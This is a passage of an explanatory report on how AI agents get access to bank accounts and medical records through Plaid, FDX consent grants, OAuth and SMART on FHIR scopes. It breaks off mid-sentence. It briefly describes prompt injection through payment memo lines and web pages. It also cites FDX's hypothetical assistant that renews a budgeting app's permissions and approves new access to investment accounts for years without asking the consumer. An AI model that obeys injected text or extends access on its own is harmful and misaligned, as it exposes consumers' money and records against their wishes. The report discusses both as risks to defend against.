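# What Banks and Health Data Holders Owe Consumers Who Connect AI Agents

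## What happens when a consumer connects an AI agent to a bank account or medical record?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to do tasks for a user, such as looking up a balance, comparing two blood tests or paying a bill. In 2026 the companies that run the best-known assistants began connecting them to customers' bank accounts and medical records. Banks, hospitals and insurers had built their systems for human customers and conventional apps. They now have to decide whether they must give agents access, on what terms, and who pays if an agent does something the customer never wanted.

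What happens depends a good deal on how the agent gets access. An agent with a customer's password can do almost anything the customer can do on the bank's website, while one with a narrow digital key may be able to read only last month's transactions.

### Who is involved

The agent works between the consumer and the data provider, the institution that holds the consumer's account or record. Data providers include banks, card issuers, hospitals, health insurers and vendors of hospital records software, such as the large American companies Epic and Oracle Health. The company that runs the agent (OpenAI, in ChatGPT's case) makes the agreement with the consumer, stores whatever data comes back and decides which tools the agent has.

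Often there is also an aggregator, a company that connects apps and agents to many data providers so that each app doesn't have to build thousands of its own connections. Plaid is the dominant one in American banking. According to PYMNTS's *Plaid Gives Sierra's AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts*, Plaid links to more than 12,000 financial institutions, and by its own count roughly half of US adults with a bank account have used its connection window, Plaid Link, at least once.

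An agent that asks for a consumer's data may represent a business rather than the consumer. Sierra, which makes customer-service agents for businesses, has added Plaid Link to its product, so a lender's agent can ask a loan applicant for bank access during a chat. The applicant still has to approve the connection through Plaid. If the applicant's credit score falls short, the agent can examine income and spending instead and continue the application. The Paypers reports that the integration also lets such agents help with payments.

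### Logging in with the consumer's password

The crudest way to connect an agent is credential sharing, in which the consumer gives the agent a username and password and the agent logs in as the consumer. To pay a gas bill, for example, the agent opens the bank's website in a browser it controls, enters the username and password, and asks the consumer for the one-time code if the bank sends one. It then reads each page, as text or as a screenshot, and clicks and types until it reaches the payment form.

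Some products have the consumer type the password into the browser window and then return control to the agent, so the language model never receives the password. This protects the password but does little to restrict the agent, because the logged-in session lets it do anything the consumer can do.

With this method, the consumer cannot limit the agent's access. An agent sent to check a balance could also add a payee or change the postal address. To shut it out, the consumer has to end the session or change the password, and changing the password also cuts off any other service that relied on the old one. The agent looks to the bank like the customer logging in, perhaps from an unfamiliar computer, and banks and agent companies disagree about whether the bank may block the agent.

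### How a consumer can grant access without a password

OAuth is the usual remedy. It is a technical standard, whose widely used second version the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2012, and it lets a consumer give an app limited access to an account without giving it the password. The app's company first registers with the data provider, which issues the app an identifier and, in most cases, a secret that stays on the company's servers. A connection then goes like this:

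1. The consumer picks a bank or hospital inside the app. The app sends the consumer's browser to the provider's own site, together with the app's identifier and a list of the access it wants.
2. The consumer logs in there. The password goes to the provider, and the app never handles it.
3. The provider shows a consent screen with the app's name and the data at stake. The consumer agrees or declines, and may be able to choose particular accounts.
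4. The provider sends the browser back to the app with a short-lived code.
5. The app's server sends that code and the app's secret to the provider, and receives an access token in return. The token is a long string of characters that works as a revocable digital key.
6. The app attaches the token to every request it sends through the provider's API, the interface through which one program requests data or actions from another. The provider checks the token each time and answers or refuses.

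Step 4 uses a code instead of sending the token because web addresses end up in browser histories and logs. A thief who copied the code from one of those would still lack the secret needed to exchange it for a token.

Access tokens usually expire, often within about an hour. The provider commonly issues a refresh token as well, which the app can exchange for a new access token without another login, even when the consumer isn't using the app. An assistant needs this ongoing access to be useful between conversations. ChatGPT, for example, syncs connected bank accounts automatically and can send an unprompted update when new medical records arrive.

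The consumer can revoke access either with the provider or in the app, after which the provider rejects the tokens. Revocation stops new requests but does not affect copies already made. What happens to those copies depends on the company that made them. For example, OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, a help page current in November 2026, says synced account data will be deleted within 30 days of disconnection, but anything already in the consumer's chat history will remain until the consumer deletes those conversations.

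Each token has a scope, which sets the data or actions it covers. A scope might cover the transactions on one checking account but not the same customer's savings account. The most important distinction in a scope is between read access, which is permission to see data, and write access, which is permission to change something or move money.

An agent's access can be "read-only" in two ways. If the provider issues a token that permits only reading, a payment request fails no matter what software sent it or why. If the token permits payments but the company has given its agent no payment tool, the limit lasts only until the company changes that design. The two look the same to the consumer.

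### Connecting through an aggregator: ChatGPT and Claude as money assistants

OpenAI launched its bank connection for US subscribers to its Pro plan on 15 May 2026 (*A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT*, 2026). It extended the feature to the cheaper Plus plan in June and to free users by November. The consumer opens the Finances page in ChatGPT, selects Plaid, chooses one or more financial institutions, signs in, and returns to ChatGPT, which spends a few minutes syncing and sorting the data.

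An aggregator connection normally involves two keys. The bank gives one to Plaid, and Plaid gives a separate one to its client, in this case OpenAI. The bank therefore answers requests from Plaid, and OpenAI gets its data from Plaid. The consumer can cut the link in either ChatGPT's settings or the Plaid Portal, a site where people can see which apps hold their data. *What ChatGPT's new experience signals for digital finance*, by Plaid's chief technology officer Will Robinson (2026), explains that bank descriptions of transactions are often cryptic, so Plaid runs a model to work out the merchant and purpose of each payment. The agent therefore receives partly the bank's data and partly Plaid's interpretation of it.

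Plaid told American Banker that the ChatGPT link works like its links to every other company, through encrypted APIs and with the consumer's consent. But OpenAI's troubleshooting advice suggests that some people type their bank passwords into Plaid's own form, which would share them with Plaid even though ChatGPT never sees them. OpenAI advises consumers who get an "invalid credential" error to try again through Plaid, watching for typos and capital letters, because Plaid may treat a password as case-sensitive even where the bank does not. In American Banker's *OpenAI launches Plaid integration for ChatGPT Pro users*, Javelin Strategy analyst Dylan Lerner said that access to balances and transactions is different from access to usernames, passwords and account numbers.

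Once a consumer connects a bank account, ChatGPT can read balances, transactions, investments and debts. It cannot see full account numbers, move money, pay bills, place trades, change account settings, or open or close accounts. The bank still has considerable control over what ChatGPT can read. Some institutions share balances without a full transaction history, or leave out loan terms and due dates. A connection can also stall until the consumer signs in with the bank and accepts new terms or turns on third-party sharing.

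Anthropic's equivalent, which began a gradual US rollout to paying subscribers on 5 November 2026, is also read-only and runs through Plaid. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026), a consumer can link up to 16 banks, and Claude can then read up to 24 months of transactions, along with balances, credit limits and the last four digits of each account. Although both assistants use Plaid, Claude can read only the balance of an investment account, while ChatGPT can also read holdings and trades.

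By May 2026, more than 200 million people a month were asking ChatGPT about money, according to OpenAI. Most of them could not connect an account when OpenAI published that figure, so it is a poor guide to how many have done so since. The companies also intend to do more than read account data. At launch, OpenAI described a future in which a user could go from a credit-card recommendation to a submitted application inside ChatGPT, with the help of the financial software company Intuit.

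### Connecting to medical records: Health in ChatGPT

OpenAI tested its medical-records feature with a limited group from January 2026 and opened it to US adults on 23 July, according to its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The feature connects to records at hospital systems that use Epic or Oracle Health, the clinic chain One Medical and the lab-testing service Function Health, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Consumers can also add Apple Health or its Android counterpart, Health Connect, including whatever their watches and fitness apps record there.

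To connect a hospital, the consumer searches for it by name in ChatGPT and completes the hospital's own sign-in and consent steps. At the January launch, the connections ran through the aggregator b.well, which announced that OpenAI had chosen it for this role (b.well, 2026). OpenAI's help page at the time, *What is ChatGPT Health?*, said that disconnecting would delete users' records from b.well. The later help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, mentions no intermediary, so a consumer who connects today cannot tell from it whether the records pass through a third company.

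According to OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), connected accounts supply medical records, lab results, prescriptions and vital signs. ChatGPT cannot write anything back to them. If a user says they have stopped taking a drug, ChatGPT will update the medication list in its own health profile, but the hospital's list will not change. Anyone who relies on ChatGPT to keep a doctor informed could wrongly assume that the doctor knows about the change.

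OpenAI first kept health conversations in a separate area of ChatGPT, and information from there did not flow into ordinary chats. But more than 70% of testers' health conversations happened outside that area, so OpenAI made a change that matters for security. The July version lets ChatGPT draw on connected records in any conversation, for example to consider an allergy when suggesting a restaurant. In July, ChatGPT asked permission by default before doing so. By late November, it instead followed by default the user's general setting for plugins (add-ons that link ChatGPT to other services), which is "Allow low-risk actions" unless the user changes it. The stricter options are to allow only reading or to have ChatGPT always ask.

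OpenAI reported in July that more than 300 million people a week were bringing health questions to ChatGPT, up from 230 million in January. As with money, this figure counts people who ask questions, and the number who have connected their medical records would be smaller.

### Calling the provider's own interface

An agent's company can also skip the aggregator and register directly with a data provider. Consent then follows the plain OAuth sequence, and the provider issues a single token to the company itself. The provider therefore knows which company it is dealing with and can cut off that company alone. Hospitals have a common standard for this, SMART on FHIR, which adapts OAuth to medical records held in the FHIR data format. Direct registration is laborious because a company that wanted to reach every American bank this way would need thousands of separate arrangements. Aggregators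 exist largely because few companies want to do that.

OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* describes a working example for clinicians, which links a health organisation's ChatGPT workspace to the organisation's Epic system. Clinicians can use the link to review notes, medications and lab results that they already have permission to open. It is read-only, so ChatGPT cannot place orders or message patients through it. A patient's agent would need the same kind of connection, but with the patient's permissions instead of the clinician's.

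### Why an agent differs from an ordinary app

A conventional budgeting app can connect through the same aggregator as ChatGPT and hold the same kind of token, but it follows steps that programmers wrote in advance, such as fetching new transactions each night, sorting them by merchant and drawing a chart. A reviewer can read that code before release and know which requests it will send. If a payment's memo line contains an odd sentence, the app displays it.

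An agent's language model generates each step as the task proceeds. It receives the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the data fetched so far, all as text, and generates the next action from this text. The result comes back as more text, and the cycle repeats. Two requests in nearly the same words may lead to different actions, and nobody can list all the possible actions beforehand.

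Much of the text an agent reads comes from strangers. Anyone who can send a consumer a small payment can write the memo line that the consumer's agent will later read, and an agent that browses the web reads whatever site owners publish. A model may follow an instruction hidden in that text as if its user had written it, a problem security researchers call prompt injection.

How much trouble an AI agent can cause at the bank depends on how it connects. ChatGPT's finance feature works from a synced copy of the account. Ordinary code can make that copy, so the model only has to decide what to do with the copied data. An agent that has logged in with a password chooses its steps as it goes on the bank's live site, where the payment form is one click away.

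Read-only access can also lead to trouble, because the agent may have other connections that let it act. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to send a running partner a training plan based on Apple Health data. Before ChatGPT sends such a message, OpenAI runs additional checks on whether the sharing matches the user's request, and ChatGPT may ask the user to confirm. A hospital's read-only token would not restrict the message, because it limits only what ChatGPT can request from the hospital. The message goes through a different service, under the permissions the user granted there.

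## What can a connected agent see and do through a banking interface?

An agent that connects to an American or Canadian bank through an API usually does so under rules written by the Financial Data Exchange (FDX). FDX is a non-profit standards body founded in 2018, and its roughly 200 members include banks, aggregators and finance apps. In April, FDX (2026) counted more than 114 million customer accounts connected through APIs that follow its standard. Plaid adds its own categories and consent screens to connections that run through it. Both systems are designed for apps with a fixed purpose.

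### What an FDX permission contains

When a consumer agrees to share data, the bank's system creates a record called a consent grant. Plaid's *Consent API*, a guide for banks that manage these records through Plaid, lists the fields. A grant has a status (active, revoked or expired), the dates of its creation and last update, and sometimes an expiry date. It names the parties: the app, the bank and the aggregator. It also lists the accounts, customer profile or documents that the app may read, and attaches one or more data clusters to each. A data cluster is a fixed bundle of information and the basic unit of permission. Plaid may request these:

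| Data cluster | What the app can read |
|---|---|
| ACCOUNT_BASIC | Account name, type and masked number |
| ACCOUNT_DETAILED | The same, plus credit limits, due dates and interest rates |
| BALANCES | Current and available balances |
| TRANSACTIONS | Amounts, dates, descriptions and merchants |
| SCHEDULED_PAYMENTS | Future payments, with amounts and frequency |
| STATEMENTS | Statements as PDF files |
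| PAYMENT_SUPPORT | Account and routing numbers and other stored payment methods |
| INVESTMENTS | Holdings, quantities and market values |
| CUSTOMER_CONTACT | Owner's name, email, phone and postal address |
| TAX | Tax forms, such as those for wages and interest |

The clusters are broad. An app with the TRANSACTIONS cluster can read wages, medical bills and donations as well as grocery purchases, because the cluster has no subdivisions. The grant has no field for a date range either, so a consumer cannot use it to share only the last three months.

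The bank also knows little about what happens to the data afterwards. According to *Financial Data Exchange (FDX)*, a guide from SecureAuth, which sells consent software, the app tells the consumer what it is requesting and the bank collects the authorization. The bank generally makes no claim about how the app will use the data.

A grant can last indefinitely because its expiry date is optional. The US consumer bureau's 2024 rule on access to financial data (the Section 1033 rule) would have made apps renew their permission every year, but a court has blocked it and the bureau is revising it. Renewal also protects consumers less if an agent handles it. FDX's *Agentic AI, Open Finance, & Technical Standards* (2026) describes a hypothetical consumer who tells an assistant to keep a budgeting app connected. Over the next three years, the assistant renews the permission whenever it lapses and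 also approves the app's request to see investment accounts, without anyone asking the consumer again.

Either the consumer or the bank can end a grant early. The bank records who ended it and whether the reason was the consumer's choice, a business rule or a security problem. Plaid then notifies the app and stops sending it data. If a consumer has given the same app several grants, each must be revoked separately.

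The standard's security profile covers how the app and the bank authenticate each other and protect the token. In April 2025, FDX's members were deciding whether to approve a profile built on FAPI 2.0, a stricter version of OAuth from the OpenID Foundation. In a submission to the US consumer bureau, the OpenID Foundation (2025) argued that FAPI 2.0 closes critical gaps in OAuth. One gap is that an ordinary token works for anyone who holds it. Under FAPI 2.0 the app must also prove that it holds a particular cryptographic key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. This does not stop an app's own agent from making a request it shouldn't, because the app has both the token and the key.

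### What Plaid adds

Before Plaid Link opens, the app's developer chooses which Plaid products to request, such as Transactions for payment history or Auth for account and routing numbers. Plaid then shows the consumer, in plain words, the kinds of data those products need. Plaid's *Data Transparency Messaging Guide* lists the data required for each product. The Transactions product requires transaction data, account and balance information, and contact information. Nearly every product that reads bank data requires the last two, whether or not the app has a use for them.

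Once the consumer has signed in and selected accounts, the app receives an access token. Each token covers one login at one institution, so an agent needs three tokens to read accounts at three banks. Many data providers issue tokens that expire after an hour. Plaid's tokens have no set expiry, but the bank's permission behind a token may lapse.

How much the consumer can refuse depends on the developer. Plaid's *Choosing how to initialize products* describes four ways to request a product:

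- A required product must be available, or the connection fails.
- A "required if supported" product is compulsory wherever the bank offers it. A consumer who withholds it on the bank's consent screen has to try again.
- An optional product can fail or be declined without stopping the connection.
- For an "additional consented" product, Plaid collects permission immediately but fetches no data until the app asks for it, perhaps months later.

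Plaid suggests that a budgeting app with a few users who also transfer money should make Transactions required and Auth, which provides account numbers, optional. Those few users then don't have to go through Link, Plaid's account-connection flow, a second time. But the app also collects account numbers from many people who only want a budget.

Each developer must also pick up to three purposes from Plaid's list, such as "Track and manage your finances" or "Pay your bills". A consumer sees the chosen purposes in Link only after clicking "Learn more". Plaid does not check that the purposes match the products, so a developer can choose a payment purpose without using any payment product. Plaid also shows the purposes in the Plaid Portal and to its partner banks.

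If an app requests data that the consumer has not agreed to share, Plaid returns an error, and the app has to send the consumer back through Link to ask for consent. An agent's language model cannot generate anything that gets around this limit, but an app that collected broad consent at the start will rarely run into it.

Plaid says on its page for AI companies, *The platform for building trusted AI experiences*, that the app or its developer determines how AI uses the data. Plaid's *Developer Policy* (2026) lets it suspend or cut off a developer who breaks its rules, but only after a violation.

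Plaid runs a server that agents can connect to directly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI systems to outside tools. The server's tools are for the developer's own staff, who can have an agent run diagnostics and analytics on their Plaid integration. Access requires a separate token with a scope for that purpose.

### How permission to read can lead to a payment

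Most North American banks have not built a way for outside apps to make payments on a customer's behalf, except in special partnerships, according to FDX's (2026) recap of a July webinar. An agent with a bank token therefore usually can't send money through the bank's API, but it may be able to read the account and routing numbers, which in the United States are enough to take money out of an account.

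The reason is the Automated Clearing House (ACH) network, which carries direct deposits, bill payments and other transfers between American banks. A gas company collecting a bill over ACH goes through these steps:

1. The customer authorizes the debit, often by ticking a box on the company's website.
2. The company sends its own bank or payment processor the customer's routing number, account number and the amount.
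3. That bank passes the request to one of the network's two operators, the Federal Reserve or The Clearing House, which forwards it to the customer's bank.
4. The customer's bank takes the money from the account.

The customer's bank does not normally ask the customer to approve the debit, and it never sees an access token. It relies on the company's bank to vouch that the customer agreed. If the customer did not agree, they have to dispute the payment afterwards.

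An agent can start an ACH debit by typing the account and routing numbers into the payment form of any business that accepts them. It cannot submit the debit directly, because that requires an account with a bank or payment processor. Before accepting a payment, some businesses check that the payer controls the account by sending two tiny deposits and asking for the exact amounts. An agent that can read the account's transactions can read those amounts.

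The consent screen doesn't make it obvious that sharing account details can let an agent move money. Plaid's Transfer product, which moves money, asks for balances, contact information and "Account and routing number", all of which sound like information to view. Sharing PDF statements can create the same risk, since many banks print the full account number on them. ChatGPT's finance feature avoids some of this risk because, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT cannot see full account numbers.

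Ending an app's access does not cancel an account number it already has. FDX notes that people who disconnect a bank from a payments app probably don't expect the app to forget their account number. An ordinary account number also stays the same for years, and the customer cannot revoke it without closing the account.

Some banks give apps tokenized account numbers, which stand in for the real number and lead to the same account. Chase, PNC and US Bank supply them through Plaid, according to Plaid's *What is a tokenized account number (TAN)?* They look like real account numbers, so companies can use them for ACH payments without changing their systems. Akoya, another aggregator, explains in its *Account Number Tokenization FAQs* that either The Clearing House or the customer's bank swaps the real number back in. Each app gets a different number for the same account, according to *Instant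 Account Verification* from MX, a third aggregator. A bank can therefore shut off one app's number and leave the others working.

These numbers can still move money while they are active. Expiry and revocation limit how long a number works, but not how much money a company can take with it. *Manage bank accounts with Tokenized Account Numbers*, from the payment processor Stripe, explains that some banks let customers revoke the numbers and others don't.

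From August 2025, some of PNC's substitute numbers expired automatically 12 months after the customer first linked the account. Stripe's *Prevent ACH payment and payout failures* warned businesses that payments would fail as a result. PNC has since paused the policy, though its customers can still revoke numbers in online banking. Automatic expiry cuts off agents that customers have forgotten, but it also stops payments they still want to make, such as rent.

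### An example: finding unused subscriptions

Suppose a consumer asks an agent to find subscriptions they haven't used in the last 90 days. The agent would usually get the data through Plaid's Transactions product, which includes a feature for identifying recurring payments.

| | What the task needs | What the usual permission provides | The gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Date, amount and merchant for each regular charge | Every transaction, with categories and sometimes locations | All spending and income unrelated to subscriptions |
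| Period | 90 days for monthly charges, about a year for annual ones | Up to 24 months | Between 12 and 21 months of extra history |
| Accounts | A name to tell one account from another | Name, type, masked number and balances | Balances |
| Identity | Nothing | Name, email, phone and address | All of it |
| Use of each service | When the consumer last used it | Nothing | The agent has to find this elsewhere |

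The first four rows show the agent getting too much. A developer can set the app to request a shorter history from Plaid, but the consumer can't impose that limit through the grant. A strict 90-day limit would also be a mistake here, because the agent would miss a subscription that renewed last spring and has gone unused since. It is hard to say in advance exactly how much data even a simple task needs.

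In the last row, the agent gets too little information. A bank statement can show that someone paid for a streaming service but not whether they watched anything. Subscriptions bought through a phone's app store may appear only as a charge from Apple or Google. To do the job well, the agent would have to ask the consumer or look at their email, and connecting their email would give it far more access than the bank did.

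Apps collected this much data before agents existed. An exhibit in EPIC's *In re Rocket Companies, Inc* (2022), a complaint from a privacy group unrelated to the records company Epic, shows the Rocket Money app asking users to link their checking account and credit cards so that it could find their subscriptions. An agent, though, might do more than find subscriptions. FDX gives the example of a budgeting assistant whose user asks whether they are paying too much for insurance. Answering that takes data nobody mentioned when the user gave consent, so the easiest solution for a developer is to ask for everything at the start.

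The UK's Open Banking standard would fit the subscription task better. It has separate permission codes for basic and detailed transaction data and for outgoing and incoming payments, and a consent can include start and end dates for the transactions. An agent could request a year of outgoing payments without seeing the consumer's wages. But aggregators' permissions can be less specific. *General Data API concepts*, from the British aggregator TrueLayer, lists a single "transactions" permission that developers add to accounts or cards. TrueLayer does separate out direct debits and standing orders, and a list of direct debits would help find subscriptions, though it would omit any paid by card. Developers can also choose one-time instead of recurring access, which would suit a single search.

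### What the permission doesn't record

A normal grant of access does not show whether an app is an agent. FDX describes an expense-tracking company that replaces its nightly script with an agent, which decides which accounts to query and how far back to look. The agent uses the credentials that the bank gave the company years earlier, so the bank sees the same caller. The grant has categories for the app, the bank and the aggregator, but none for an agent.

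The grant also doesn't specify the agent's task. Plaid's list of purposes comes closest, but one of them, "Track and manage your finances", would cover finding subscriptions, reviewing every purchase over two years or working out how much the consumer could afford to borrow.

A read grant has no spending limit, even though it may include an account number that can be used to make payments. Some American checking accounts allow ACH payments only for rent or a mortgage, but that restriction is on the account, so it applies to every app. Plaid planned to exclude these accounts from Link starting in October 2026 unless a developer opts in.

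Finally, the grant does not show where the data goes next. If a budgeting app sends transactions to another company's language model, the bank's records may not name that company. FDX calls this the "third-hop problem". A developer can reduce it by sending the model only a merchant code to classify and keeping the transactions on its own servers, but the grant looks the same either way. With ChatGPT, one company runs both the app and the model, so the bank's records identify the right firm, but they still don't show which other tools ChatGPT might pass the data to.

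### What changed in 2026

FDX spent much of the year studying these problems. Its task force on agents, set up in late 2025, published its questions in April and received 30 submissions totalling more than 500 pages. In April it also found that no outside body had set technical standards for agents that read bank data with a consumer's permission.

By the July webinar, FDX had proposals that closely matched the gaps. They included a signal showing whether a request comes from an agent or a person, permissions tied to a purpose and a time limit, information about where data goes after the app receives it, and finer controls than OAuth scopes allow. FDX also raised the possibility of an "agent-safe" version of its API standard. Its task force was due to take up these proposals in the autumn. Contributors disagreed about whether agents need their own identity, since some thought that existing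 contracts and registration already make the company behind an agent responsible.

Plaid's changelog for March to August 2026 lists no special permission for agents, although from June Plaid required apps to get explicit permission before using its payment-risk scores. In April it released an experimental command-line tool that lets developers or AI agents fetch transactions, investments and debts without writing code. On the same day it introduced free trial accounts, with a simpler approval process for people who aren't businesses. Someone could now register with Plaid, connect their own bank and let an agent query it, with no AI company named as the recipient of the data.

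New assistants are connecting on much the same terms as ChatGPT and Claude. In November, Plaid began giving an assistant called Instinct read-only bank connections, according to PYMNTS's *Plaid Powers Instinct AI Assistant’s Ability to Have Personalized Financial Conversations* (2026). Canada chose FDX that month as the technical standards body for its national open banking system, according to Sandle's *Canada gives open banking its rulebook as FDX becomes technical standards authority* (2026). Canadian banks will start by sharing data, and apps are due to be allowed to make payments at a later stage.

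## What can a connected agent see and do through a health-record interface?

Hospitals can give an app narrower permissions than banks usually can. An app can ask for only a patient's laboratory results, and permission to read is separate from permission to write. But an app can also ask for the whole record in one short line of text, and the permission doesn't show whether the app is an agent.

### How FHIR divides a medical record

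FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a data format from HL7, an international standards body for health data. It splits a medical record into small units called resources, each with a type. A Patient resource holds someone's name, birth date and contact details. An Observation holds one measurement or finding, such as a blood-sugar result, a blood pressure or whether the patient smokes. A Condition is a diagnosis, a MedicationRequest is a prescription, and a DocumentReference points to a document such as a doctor's note.

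An app gets these resources through the hospital's API. It can fetch one resource by its ID or search for all those that match a description, such as every Observation for one patient since 2023.

### How to read a SMART scope

SMART on FHIR adds a common way of writing scopes to the OAuth sequence described earlier. In HL7's *SMART App Launch*, the guide to the standard, a scope for medical data starts with one of three contexts:

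- `patient/` covers the record of a single patient.
- `user/` covers whatever the person who logged in can see. For a nurse, that could be every patient on the ward.
- `system/` covers an automated program that runs with no user present, such as a nightly export. The hospital sets its permissions in advance.

A resource type and the actions the app may take follow the context. Version 1 of the standard had only broad actions. `patient/Observation.read` let an app read all of a patient's observations, `.write` let it make changes, and `.*` allowed both. Version 2 uses a letter for each action: c for create, r for read, u for update, d for delete and s for search. The old `.read` is now `.rs`, and `.write` is `.cud`. The letters must stay in that order, partly so that no server misreads the old `.read` as "r" and "d" and lets an app delete records.

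Version 2 also added filters. This scope is for an app that needs only laboratory results:

`patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory`

- `patient/` limits the app to one patient.
- `Observation` limits it to measurements and findings.
- `.rs` lets it read and search, but not change anything.
- `?category=laboratory` leaves out observations that don't have the laboratory label. Live systems use a longer version of this filter, which also identifies the list that the label comes from.

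Compare a scope that a clinic's scheduling software might request:

`user/Appointment.cruds`

- `user/` covers every patient whose appointments the logged-in employee can see.
- `Appointment` limits the app to bookings.
- `.cruds` allows all five actions, including deletion.
- There is no filter, so past and future appointments of every kind are included.

A scope can give an app only the access that its user already has. *Authorization Scopes*, a developer guide from the records vendor Greenway Health, explains that an app cannot retrieve the records of every patient in a practice if its user isn't allowed to see them.

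HL7 requires servers that use version 2 to support filtering by category, but it treats several more elaborate filters as experimental. Category filters are imprecise because a record can have more than one category. According to HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, which adapts FHIR for the United States, a laboratory filter lets through any record in the laboratory category, whatever other categories it has.

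The hospital's server doesn't have to grant what the app requests. In HL7's example, an app requests permission to read and change a patient's allergies, and the server might grant only reading or refuse everything. The token response lists the scopes the server granted, and the app should check them. This check matters more for an agent, because a language model may treat missing data as a fact about the patient. Suppose a patient shares only laboratory results and then asks about their blood pressure. Unless the developer's software indicates to the model that it can't access those readings, the agent might answer that none are on record.

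### Which patient, and for how long

An app learns which patient its `patient/` scopes cover from separate information called launch context. When a doctor opens an app from inside the hospital's records software, the software can send the app the identity of the patient whose chart is open. A patient's agent starts outside that software, so it requests the scope `launch/patient` to have the server determine the patient during login. A parent who can see a child's record may have to choose between their own record and the child's. The app then receives the chosen patient's ID with its token, and its `patient/` scopes work for that patient only.

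An agent requests the `offline_access` scope to get a refresh token that still works after the user has left. An agent that answers one question during a chat doesn't need this scope. The `online_access` scope keeps the connection going only while the user is online.

### An example: charting three years of blood-sugar tests

Suppose a patient with diabetes asks an agent to chart their blood-sugar tests from the past three years. The agent needs the date, value and unit of each result, which it could get with `launch/patient` and the laboratory scope above. It wouldn't need `offline_access`, because it makes the chart only once.

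HL7 recommends, but does not require, that apps request only the data they need and only for as long as they need it. Its list of the most commonly used scopes starts with `patient/*.rs`, where the asterisk means every resource type. The table compares what each scope would let the agent read, assuming the hospital grants it in full.

| Part of the record | `patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory` | `patient/*.rs` |
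|---|---|---|
| Blood-sugar results | Yes | Yes |
| Other laboratory results, such as pregnancy or HIV tests | Yes | Yes |
| Blood pressure, weight, smoking and drinking | No | Yes |
| Past and present diagnoses | No | Yes |
| Doctors' notes and attached documents | No | Yes |
| Medicines | No | Yes |
| Name, address and phone number | No | Yes |
| Types of record that the hospital adds later | No | Yes |

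Wasatch's *Scopes Reference*, a page for developers connecting to the organisation's records, lists separate scopes for diagnoses, clinical notes, diagnostic reports and medicines. A single Observation scope covers laboratory results, vital signs and social history.

The last row of the table follows from how HL7 defines the asterisk, which covers data the server may offer later as well as what it has now. HL7's example is a hospital that shares only basic personal details today and adds genetic data later. HL7 says the consent screen should warn patients that this can happen.

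Some apps instead list the types one by one, with a similar result. A scope list in *SMART on FHIR*, documentation from the health-data company Opala, includes medicines, procedures, questionnaire answers, relatives, all observations and many other types.

Even the narrow scope gives the agent more access than it needs. The scope covers every laboratory test, with no limit on dates. A well-designed agent would request only blood-sugar results from the past three years, but the agent sets those limits itself in each request, and the token doesn't require them. SMART's grammar could in principle put the test's code and the date range into the scope, but an app can't count on hospitals to support that.

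### What certified records software must support

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies records software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals receive financial incentives for using certified software. As a result, the vast majority of American records systems are certified, according to *ONC Certification Program* by MITRE, a non-profit that builds the government's testing tools. Since January 2026, certified software has had to support version 2 of SMART's scopes.

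ONC's *HL7 FHIR API Criterion at § 170.315(g)(10)* sets out the details. The software must support filters for two resource types:

- For Observation, an app can request laboratory results, vital signs, clinical tests, surveys, social history or social determinants of health, such as housing problems.
- For Condition, it can request diagnoses from particular visits, the patient's ongoing problem list or other health concerns.

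ONC does not require support for the asterisk, so an app that wants everything may have to list each type.

Patients must also be able to approve access by resource type. Someone could share their immunizations and refuse their prescriptions, even if the app asked for both. The software may group the choices under friendlier names, as long as patients can still choose type by type. ONC's explanation is less clear about whether patients can also narrow "all observations" to laboratory results. But MITRE's *Inferno Tech Talk Aug 14 2024* (2024) lists new certification tests for selecting narrower scopes when an app has requested a whole resource type, so certified software should be able to do it.

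These rules apply to software developers and don't control how each hospital sets up its consent screen. A patient trying to get an answer from an agent may well approve everything on that screen.

Patients must also be able to refuse an app's request for lasting access (`offline_access`). A clear notice of the request is enough, provided they can say no. Patients who refuse must log in and approve the app again once the access token expires.

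If the patient agrees, an agent's access could last for years. Under ONC's *Standardized API for patient and population services* (2025), health-record software must issue refresh tokens that last at least three months to any app that can keep a secret on its own servers, and must renew the token for at least another three months each time the app uses it. An agent that checks for new results every week could therefore keep its access without asking the patient again. Hospitals may set shorter periods or require a fresh login, but ONC warns that doing so too often could count as information blocking, the prohibited practice of interfering with access to health records.

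### Why patients' agents can rarely write to the record

The scope grammar lets an app change a patient's record, but certification does not require hospitals to allow it. ONC's criterion covers only services that read data and excludes creating or modifying it. For example, the scopes supported by Medplum, which makes software for building health apps, include `patient/*.rs`, which is read-only, and `user/*.cruds`, which allows every action.

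Permission to write is hard to limit. In HL7's example, an app that adds blood-pressure readings with the scope `patient/Observation.c` could also add any other kind of observation. An agent with that scope could enter a laboratory result that no laboratory had produced.

In October 2026, ONC issued a rule that cut 14 certification criteria and revised seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), says that future requirements should go beyond read-only access and that dropping older ones will make room for AI products that combine FHIR with the Model Context Protocol. But it has no section revising the patient API criterion, so certified software can remain read-only for patients' apps.

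The rule may also affect how much the public learns about these connections. When ONC proposed it, SMART Health IT warned in its *Comments on the HTI-5 Proposed Rule (RIN 0955-AA16)* that the changes to developers' reporting duties would leave only a generic count of how apps use FHIR. That count wouldn't show which scopes apps request or patients refuse.

### Insurers' records and nationwide exchange

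An agent can also get health data from an insurer. Federal rules require many health plans, including private Medicare plans, to offer members an API for their own data. The main FHIR resource in these APIs is the ExplanationOfBenefit, which records a claim, including who provided the care, when, for what diagnosis and at what price. Claims can reveal care from a clinic whose records the patient never connected. But a claim for a test usually doesn't include the result, so claims wouldn't supply the numbers for a blood-sugar chart.

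An insurer's scopes can be as broad as a hospital's. *Minimum bar*, an informal, undated developers' note that uses claims data as an example, describes a plan to support only `patient/*.read` at first. With only that scope, a patient would have to share everything or nothing.

A nationwide network offers a way to collect records from many providers at once. The Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA) is a government-backed arrangement that links health-data networks, and one of its uses is Individual Access Services, through which people request their own records:

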